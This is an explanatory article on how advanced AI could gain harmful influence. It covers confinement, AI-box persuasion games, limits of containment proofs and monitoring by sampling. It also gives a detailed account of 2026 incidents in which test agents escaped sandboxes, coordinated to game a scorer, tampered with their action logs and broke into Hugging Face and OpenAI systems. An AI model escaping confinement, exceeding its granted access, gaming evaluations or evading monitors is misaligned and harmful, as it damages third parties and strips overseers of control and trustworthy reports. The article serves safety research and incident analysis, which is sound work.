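# How an advanced AI could gain harmful influence: confinement, escape and spread through deployed systems

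## What a threat model of AI harm has to specify

AI safety researchers have proposed several ways an advanced AI could gain influence that nobody meant it to have. It might persuade the people who read its answers to do what it wants. It might break out of the computer system that holds it, run copies of itself without permission, or misuse the access that its work requires. Or institutions might hand it so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the most worry, and much of the disagreement is about what the AI would have to be able to do, what it could access, and who would be able to notice.

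A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what access, and what could stop it. The term comes from computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack on a particular thing and its defence, whether the thing is a piece of data, a single computer or a whole system. For example, a bank's security staff might write down that a thief with a clerk's password could move money out overnight, and that requiring a second signature on large transfers would stop him. The staff can check every part of that description, whereas a statement like "hackers might rob the bank" is too vague to check.

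AI makes threat modelling harder because the system that needs protecting may also be the source of the danger. A thief might steal an AI model, or the model might copy itself out. Some of the cases below involve no attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on whether people could lose control of AI.

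### Models, weights, agents and permissions

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strengths of these connections are numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

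A model on its own only produces output. An agent is a model that people have set up to take actions with tools over many steps. Ordinary software carries out the model's output as commands, such as opening a file or running a program, returns the results to the model as new input, and repeats this until the task ends or someone stops it. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. This lets them assign tasks, including hacking exercises, that could do damage on a live network.

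What an agent can do after testing depends heavily on where people deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes three features of that setting. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, which is high for energy grids. Access is the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code or making payments. An agent can have internet access without permission to make payments.

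A limit on what an AI is permitted to do may exist only as an instruction, though, with no technical barrier to enforce it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Evidently nothing in the software prevented this, so a threat model that recorded only what the agent was allowed to do would have missed the case.

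### What it means to lose control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions roughly agree on this but differ on how severe the loss must be. The first edition of the expert-written *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition tightened this by requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, under which people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this definition already covers the deleted database. That incident does not meet the definition in either edition of the expert report, because people regained control easily.

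The difference between a recovery that is "extremely costly" and one that is "impossible" also matters in practice, because a government can still plan for a costly recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on this difference.

People can lose control of an AI in two ways. In active loss of control, the AI undermines human control, for example by concealing what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may have emerged without anyone intending it. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to an AI that does not resist oversight, but they fail to oversee it because its decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, or because they trust those decisions too much to check them. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two reasons to take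 passive loss of control seriously. Psychologists have documented many cases of automation bias, the habit of complacently accepting what an automated system recommends. Companies and governments racing against rivals may also delegate more than they otherwise would.

Most research concerns active loss of control. The 2025 report noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study, and the 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control mentions them only in a footnote. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 experimental studies, also leaves them out. The shortage of evidence on passive loss of control therefore partly reflects where researchers have looked, and is not a reason for reassurance.

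In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to all these definitions, which is that writers seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, command over an AI matters at most as a means for people to get the things they care about, such as a dependable food supply. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if faulty software leaves a power company's engineers unable to keep the grid running, neither the engineers nor the AI controls the grid.

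The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time and do not require anything close to superintelligence, so the definition does little to identify the cases that call for new precautions. The narrower sense, in which people can no longer steer, correct or stop the AI, is easier to work with. Their objection is still useful because it suggests that a threat model should specify what people would lose as well as which AI they would lose control of.

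### Grading the outcome

A deleted database and the end of humanity are too different to treat as one kind of harm. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade cases on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started.

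To see what other writers had in mind, they went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 described an outcome concretely enough for anyone to estimate its cost. From these they derived three grades:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here. So does a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
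- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people recover slowly by taking systems offline.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is both maximal and permanent, above all human extinction. The other four scenarios belong to it.

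Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the $1 billion loss at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of their 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold. They infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" to refer to the mishaps of present-day AI. This is a fair finding about usage, but they had selected works that reflect on the implications of future AI, which were likely to focus on large disasters.

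The severity and persistence scales are also less independent than they look, because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both. They argue that harms which take longer to stop usually cost more. Their chart therefore cannot show a severe but brief disaster or a mild but permanent loss. A mild but permanent loss has no obvious place in the three grades either, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* expects cases beyond recovery to vary in severity and not always to end in catastrophe. The grades are best used as rough categories, and Stix and colleagues warn against treating the boundaries as exact.

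### Two questions that sort the routes

The grades describe how an episode ends but not how it begins. The literature varies widely on how episodes begin. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers use "loss of control" for the sudden breakout of a powerful AI from a laboratory and others for a slow growth of society's dependence on AI. It helps to ask whether the AI is running where its developer allows, either on the developer's own machines or with a customer, and whether it acts through access that people gave it.

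| Route | Running where its developer allows? | Acting through access people gave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of confinement | Yes | Yes, though it can only give answers |
| Sandbox escape | Yes, at the outset | No |
| Internal rogue deployment | No, though on the developer's computers | Sometimes, at the start |
| External rogue deployment | No, and on computers elsewhere | No |
| Misuse of granted access | Yes | Yes |
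| Gradual transfer of decisions | Yes | Yes, and people keep adding to it |

Confinement means keeping an AI in a system from which it can affect the world only through a few permitted channels. A "rogue deployment" is a running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. The term comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Either a person or the AI can start one. A thief who runs stolen weights in his own data centre creates an external rogue deployment, and an employee who runs the model without the monitoring creates an internal one. The "sometimes" in the table covers an agent that uses the computing power it already has for its work to start an unmonitored copy of itself.

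The same two answers apply to confinement, misuse of granted access and gradual transfer, but these cases differ in how much the AI can access and who expands that access. A confined AI can influence only the people who read its output, an agent with broad permissions can act directly, and in a gradual transfer people keep widening the AI's permissions.

Suppose a power company uses an AI coding assistant to maintain the software behind its grid. If the company keeps the assistant on an isolated machine where it can only print suggestions, confinement fails when a persuasive suggestion leads an engineer to install a harmful change. In a sandbox escape, the assistant gets from a sealed-off test copy of the grid software to the live network. An internal rogue deployment would happen at the AI's developer, which uses the same model for research, if a copy started running there with no monitor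 reading its output. In an external rogue deployment, a copy of the weights runs on rented servers abroad, where neither the developer nor the power company can switch it off. In misuse of granted access, the company has let the assistant install updates at its substations, and the assistant uses that permission to disable their safety equipment without having to break in. In a gradual transfer, the company lets the assistant schedule repairs, then balance the load, then buy the electricity, until nobody on the staff could run the grid without it.

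All six can end in a blackout, but they call for different defences. An alarm on large outgoing data transfers might detect the weights being copied out, but it would not protect the substations.

### Sequences, and harm without malice

One route can lead into another. Redwood Research describes any catastrophe involving a rogue deployment in two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are still in force, which allows an unmonitored copy to start. That copy then causes the catastrophe. The power company's assistant might escape its sandbox, find the passwords for a cloud computing account, and end up with a copy running on rented servers. A slow transfer of decisions can also make misuse easier, since every task the company hands over brings new permissions. A threat model that stops at the first broken barrier leaves out most of the sequence, including any later point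 at which someone could still intervene.

None of the routes requires an AI that hates people or is conscious. Both editions of the expert report define the relevant capabilities by what a system observably does. "Deception", for example, means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system experiences anything. Much of the concern is about misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Uuk and colleagues distinguish this from loss of control. They note that people might keep a misaligned system under control with sufficient safety measures, and might lose control of one that seeks no power but is unpredictable. Stix and colleagues add malfunctions, which they expect to happen occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. Barrett and colleagues point out that a larger system can be dangerous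 even if every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. The assistant that disables the substations' safety equipment may be taking literally a badly worded request to reduce false alarms.

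## An AI that can act only through its answers

A power company that keeps its coding assistant on an isolated machine, where it can only print suggestions, is relying on confinement. Computer scientists were studying how to confine ordinary programs in the early 1970s, and they found that a program with no obvious way to communicate often has several less obvious ones. AI adds a further difficulty because people build it for its answers, and a useful answer is also a possible means of influence.

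### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on his confidential data. For example, a firm might use a program it bought to work out its payroll taxes. If the program gets the taxes wrong, the firm has the wrong figures as evidence and can ask for its money back, but it will generally see no sign if the program secretly passes the salaries to the person who wrote it. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

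Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service, and a program could hide a few bits of data in the amounts it charges. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication. For example, a program that switches between heavy and light use of the computer changes how fast other programs run, and one of those programs could read the pattern as a message. Making the effect fainter slows this channel but does not close it, because a suitable code can get a message through any amount of noise unless the effect is exactly zero.

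The simplest cure would be total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", because even routine operations go through the operating system, as do some of the leaks. He proposed instead that the customer should dictate everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity to mask the pattern, which could use a lot of computing resources. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative, in the 1973 paper, was to tolerate some leakage and limit how much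 information the covert channels could carry.

The paper also required a confined program to have no memory from one use to the next, since otherwise it could collect data and hand it over later. Developers can meet this condition with an AI model by resetting it after every conversation. However, a user who pastes earlier answers into a new question restores some of the memory that the reset removed.

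A more important difference is who needs protection. Lampson wanted to stop a program from communicating with anyone except the customer who had called it. The customer was entitled to the answer, which could at worst be wrong. When the confined program is a capable AI, the answer itself may endanger the customer. Even if the power company blocked every covert channel, the AI's answer could persuade an engineer to install a change that causes a blackout.

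### Oracles, boxes and leakproof worlds

Writers on AI have considered confinement as a precaution against superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that controlling even such a limited system would be a considerable challenge.

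Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed boxing as one of four ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises all four. Boxing restricts the AI's physical surroundings or the information that passes in and out. Incentive methods make the AI depend on a reward that people control. Stunting runs the AI on inferior hardware or gives it inferior data, and tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Each method has an obvious weakness. For example, a reward won't influence an AI that expects people not to deliver it, and a stunted AI is less useful by design. According to a summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom held that people must have their controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they might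 be unable to constrain it at all.

Philosophers have also considered a stricter ideal, a leakproof system. The AI would run inside a simulated world from which nothing could get out, and people would study it there until they were satisfied that it was safe. But studying the AI lets information out, and what the observers see can influence what they do next. The simulation would be leakproof only if nobody observed it, and then nobody could learn whether the AI was safe.

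The people confining an AI would also have to keep information from reaching it. An AI that had read enough human writing could work out what its observers would find reassuring or tempting and behave accordingly, even without communicating with them directly. Today's language models fail this condition before they are deployed, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing.

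### How much an answer can carry

If people need answers from a confined AI, they can at least limit how much it says. One proposal, which Alfonseca and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is to let the AI answer only yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each additional answer doubles the number of possible combinations, so two answers have four, three have eight, and twenty have 1,048,576. Twenty answers can therefore convey any six-digit code, since there are only a million of those.

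An answer in ordinary prose carries far more information than a yes or no. An answer of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, counting spaces. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries very roughly one bit per character, because a reader can guess so much of it from what came before. At that rate, the answer carries about 3,000 bits, and the number of different messages it could convey has 904 digits. An AI that gave one yes-or-no answer a day would need more than eight years to convey as much.

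Limiting an AI's output to 20 bits rather than 3,000 improves safety for some purposes. Narrow channels work well against data theft, the danger that worried Lampson, because stealing a large file requires moving many bits. They also leave the AI little room for argument. Someone who receives only yes-or-no answers chooses every subject, and the AI cannot flatter them, tell them a story or raise a point they had not asked about.

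But even a few bits can cause serious harm if people act on them. Suppose a chemist asks an AI twenty yes-or-no questions to narrow a million candidate drugs down to one. The answers can lead her to a useful drug, but the same twenty bits could lead her to a poisonous compound, so no limit on the number of bits could allow the first and prevent the second. A single bit is enough to cause harm if the question is whether a reactor is safe to restart. The chemist can protect herself by testing the compound before anyone takes it, but the test would work equally well if the AI had written her an essay.

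Limiting an AI to narrow answers also removes the most value on problems where it could help most. A person who already has a list of options needs only a few bits from the AI to choose among them, but someone who needs an explanation, or a plan nobody has thought of, has to allow longer answers. A box that let nothing out would be perfectly safe, but the AI inside it would be useless.

### Persuading the gatekeeper

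Confinement also depends on the people guarding the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2002 that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its guard into releasing it. People usually replied that the guard could always say no. To settle the matter, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours against anyone who believed a guard could always refuse. The other player, the gatekeeper, could resolve in advance never to release him and would receive a small payment for holding out.

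The first game took place in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, for $10, and the second in July against David McFadzean, for $20. Both men let him out. He played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game. The AI player may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release him, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper may be as stubborn or illogical as he likes, and may even drop out of character, but he must keep talking until time is up. He must also accept the AI player's account of events inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is",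 and within the game the cure works.

Neither player may ever reveal more than the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason for this rule was that people who read a transcript would persuade themselves that they would never have fallen for that argument. He may be right, but the secrecy removes most of what anyone could learn from the games. Outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to reasoning that a real AI might use, to curiosity, or to something that made sense only as a move in a game. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game later wrote that he had not cared about the money and had wanted to see the methods. He doubted that the same approach would work on anyone with a strong reason outside the game to hold out. Yudkowsky lost the next two games, which is consistent with this view, though two games can't establish it.

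There was also a selection effect, since Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who favoured boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people took up the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage found the original rules lacking and wrote a modified set. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three. The games show that one person can sometimes talk another into something he had firmly resolved not to do. They give no usable estimate of how often an AI would succeed against a trained guard, and controlled experiments on AI persuasion are much better evidence of that.

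The games differ from a real laboratory in ways that could make them understate or overstate the risk of escape. A real AI might be far more persuasive than any human player. But a real guard would have far more than $20 at stake, could walk away from the screen, and would have colleagues to consult, while the game's rules forbid the gatekeeper to consult his friends.

The rules also don't count what may be the easier way out of the box. If the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the AI player still has not won, because the gatekeeper has not agreed to release him. In a laboratory, the purpose of having the AI would be to get blueprints from it. The engineers would repeatedly decide whether to use its next answer, without ever having to decide whether to open the box.

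### Why no program can check every program

Developers who would rather not rely on anyone's resolve could write a program that inspects the AI and lets it run only if it will do no harm. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such program can work for every possible AI.

Their proof rests on the halting problem. Some programs finish their work and stop, while others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always predict which will happen. Roughly, if such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction. It would stop if predicted to run for ever, and run for ever if predicted to stop, so the predictor would be wrong either way.

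The next step is to show that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can do no damage, and then carries out some action that definitely harms people.
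3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one operation it can perform harms people. They count an AI as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A program that carried out this strategy for every AI would have to include Harm, so no such program exists.

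The proof is correct, but people have drawn much more from it than it supports. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem. An early version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), likewise called containment impossible in principle, while the published version makes that claim about "total containment".

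The theorem concerns a checker that has to handle every possible program, but developers need to know only about the AI they have built. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this objection by comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program which prints one sentence and stops will do nothing else, and engineers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system. The theorem's core argument was also not new, since the logician Henry Gordon Rice had shown in 1953 that no general procedure can decide such questions about what programs do.

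Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that engineers could in principle design even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER's answer seems right about the theorem, but it does not make the practical problem easy, and CSER accepts that a complex program may have consequences nobody foresees.

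The theorem also allows a checker that errs on the side of caution. A container that blocks every program is trivial to write and lets nothing harmful through. It fails the definition only because it blocks harmless programs too. A better container would run a program only if it found a proof that the program was harmless. It would still block some harmless programs, but it would never run a harmful one. Turing's result rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly. Safety is still possible, as it was with short answers, but it makes the system less useful.

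The proof also doesn't apply if there is a time limit, because we can find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running it for that long. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could in the best case bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero, and most engineers would be happy with that.

The theorem also has little to do with how an oracle might cause harm. HaltHarm contains an explicit harmful action, and the only difficulty is predicting whether the program will ever reach it. An AI that can only print text has no such action, and whether its text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do afterwards. Even a complete analysis of the program would leave out those readers and their actions.

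### Whether a leaky box is worth building

Perhaps the most practical objection to confinement is that developers don't want it. Companies make money by connecting their models to customers' files, software and payments, and each connection gives the AI a way to act other than through its answers. Even developers' test systems often have some outside connection. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that agents at OpenAI reached the open internet that year from a system with a single permitted network connection.

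Many researchers have doubted that a box could hold a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a statement that researchers generally believe nobody could maintain confinement, but notes that the undecidability proof applies only to arbitrary programs. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's verdict on a boxed superintelligence, "sooner or later, it will out". Carlsmith traces the doubt to what he calls superhuman strategies, which are plans that people could not have thought of in advance, or could not recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. Guards cannot block a plan if they neither anticipate it nor recognise it as dangerous.

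This argument depends on how capable the AI is. An AI at or only somewhat above human level would have fewer such strategies, and people could detect more of them. Carlsmith therefore thinks that restricting an AI's options is most promising with these earlier systems, which could do useful work, including research on how to make their successors safe. He also argues that imperfect restrictions are still worth having, because even a superintelligence has less to gain from trying to escape if the attempt is more likely to fail.

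Confinement also makes an AI easier to monitor. Carlsmith points out that checking everything an AI does may be too expensive or too slow, and that checking a sample may miss the few actions that matter. If reviewers read nine in ten answers, chosen at random, a single harmful answer has a one in ten chance of going unchecked. If the harm requires three such answers, the chance that all three go unchecked is one in a thousand. Reviewers can read every answer when an AI gives only twenty short ones a day, but they have to sample when an agent issues thousands of commands an hour. Even if they read everything, they might not recognize a superhuman strategy because they may not understand the consequences of what they read.

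Confinement also gives developers time to collect evidence. They can slow the model down, run it in many simulated settings and compare its behaviour across them. They would learn a great deal from a failed escape, and Lampson had already remarked that a misbehaving program might be trapped by its own attempt to get out. Good behaviour would be less informative, because an AI that could infer it was being tested might underperform or cooperate until it had more access.

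The value of the delay also depends on other developers. *Superintelligence 13*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter on these methods, suggests that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a superintelligence and do not let people use its full abilities safely. Meanwhile, somebody less careful may build an unconfined one that overtakes it. The guide compares using these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term if people use the time to find a better solution.

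## Escapes from test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Within three weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had all reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real targets. Until then, the debate about boxed AI had relied largely on argument and on games between people. These cases left detailed records, though people who have read them disagree about what they mean.

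### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on hard tasks and did not intend to release. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

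OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. It ran each agent in its own sandbox and instructed it to use only the specified weakness. But the agents needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server that all the sandboxes shared.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises also had no solution, because the specified weakness cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other.

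### Two months of warnings

The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file during a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. OpenAI discovered how much control the agents had only when their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. It rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did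 not know about the message board or understand its significance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July agents reached the internet again, through a different weakness that nobody had known about. That evening an agent with an impossible exercise posted a message on the rebuilt server asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there.

On 10 July one of the agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed on the internet, and shared them with the others. Early the next morning an agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets,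 copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a computing environment that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet.

In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July. More than 40% of these took place on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

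Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July. The attack was already much weaker by then, because a large share of the agents, including the leading coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. Something other than the agents themselves probably ended their runs, but outside investigators could not establish what.

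Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the incident to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because of a second intrusion, into its own systems. On 19 July agents took control of parts of its research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. An alert led staff to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs that day. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the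 same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behaviour while its own inquiry was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

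On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in their collection for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

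OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators could state whether a removal mattered. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they point out. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stand by their findings, but they admit that a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions.

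A larger weakness is how the investigators read the evidence. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators noticed no outright lies but are not confident they would have detected them. They could check the totals for agents and messages against the server's records, so those totals are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

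About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

### A search for the scoring rules

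Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. For the next few days, hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool such a check, although OpenAI did not run one.

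Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find records there showing how the scoring worked. OpenAI's report instead describes them as trying to steal the solutions, and they did copy private files belonging to a similar set of exercises. Both motives probably played a part, but Wijk and colleagues' explanation better fits the fact that many of the agents already had their flags and were confident that their exercises had no legitimate solution.

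The agents also organised themselves. The one that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail but would give the others useful information. Some also tampered with parts of the records of their own actions. These appeared to be small trials aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people.

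### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth, from January, and then searched 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

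Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model broke into several accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised that it wasn't. Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. That model placed malicious software in the public library that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

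The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in several developers' cases. Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such incidents, links it to cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and to another OpenAI test that hit a real website. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. According to the AI Incident Database, press reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not confirmed this or fully explained what happened inside the other company. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and, by Google's account, stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google knew about this in July but disclosed it only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

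The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was milder. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills when the model found an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake. It downloaded the answers to the test but did not attack anyone. In eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier's chief executive argues that Kimi's use of the loophole suggests it lacks the internal restraints of other models. This claim is hard to accept without a comparison, because models from companies that worked hard on such restraints did far worse that summer.

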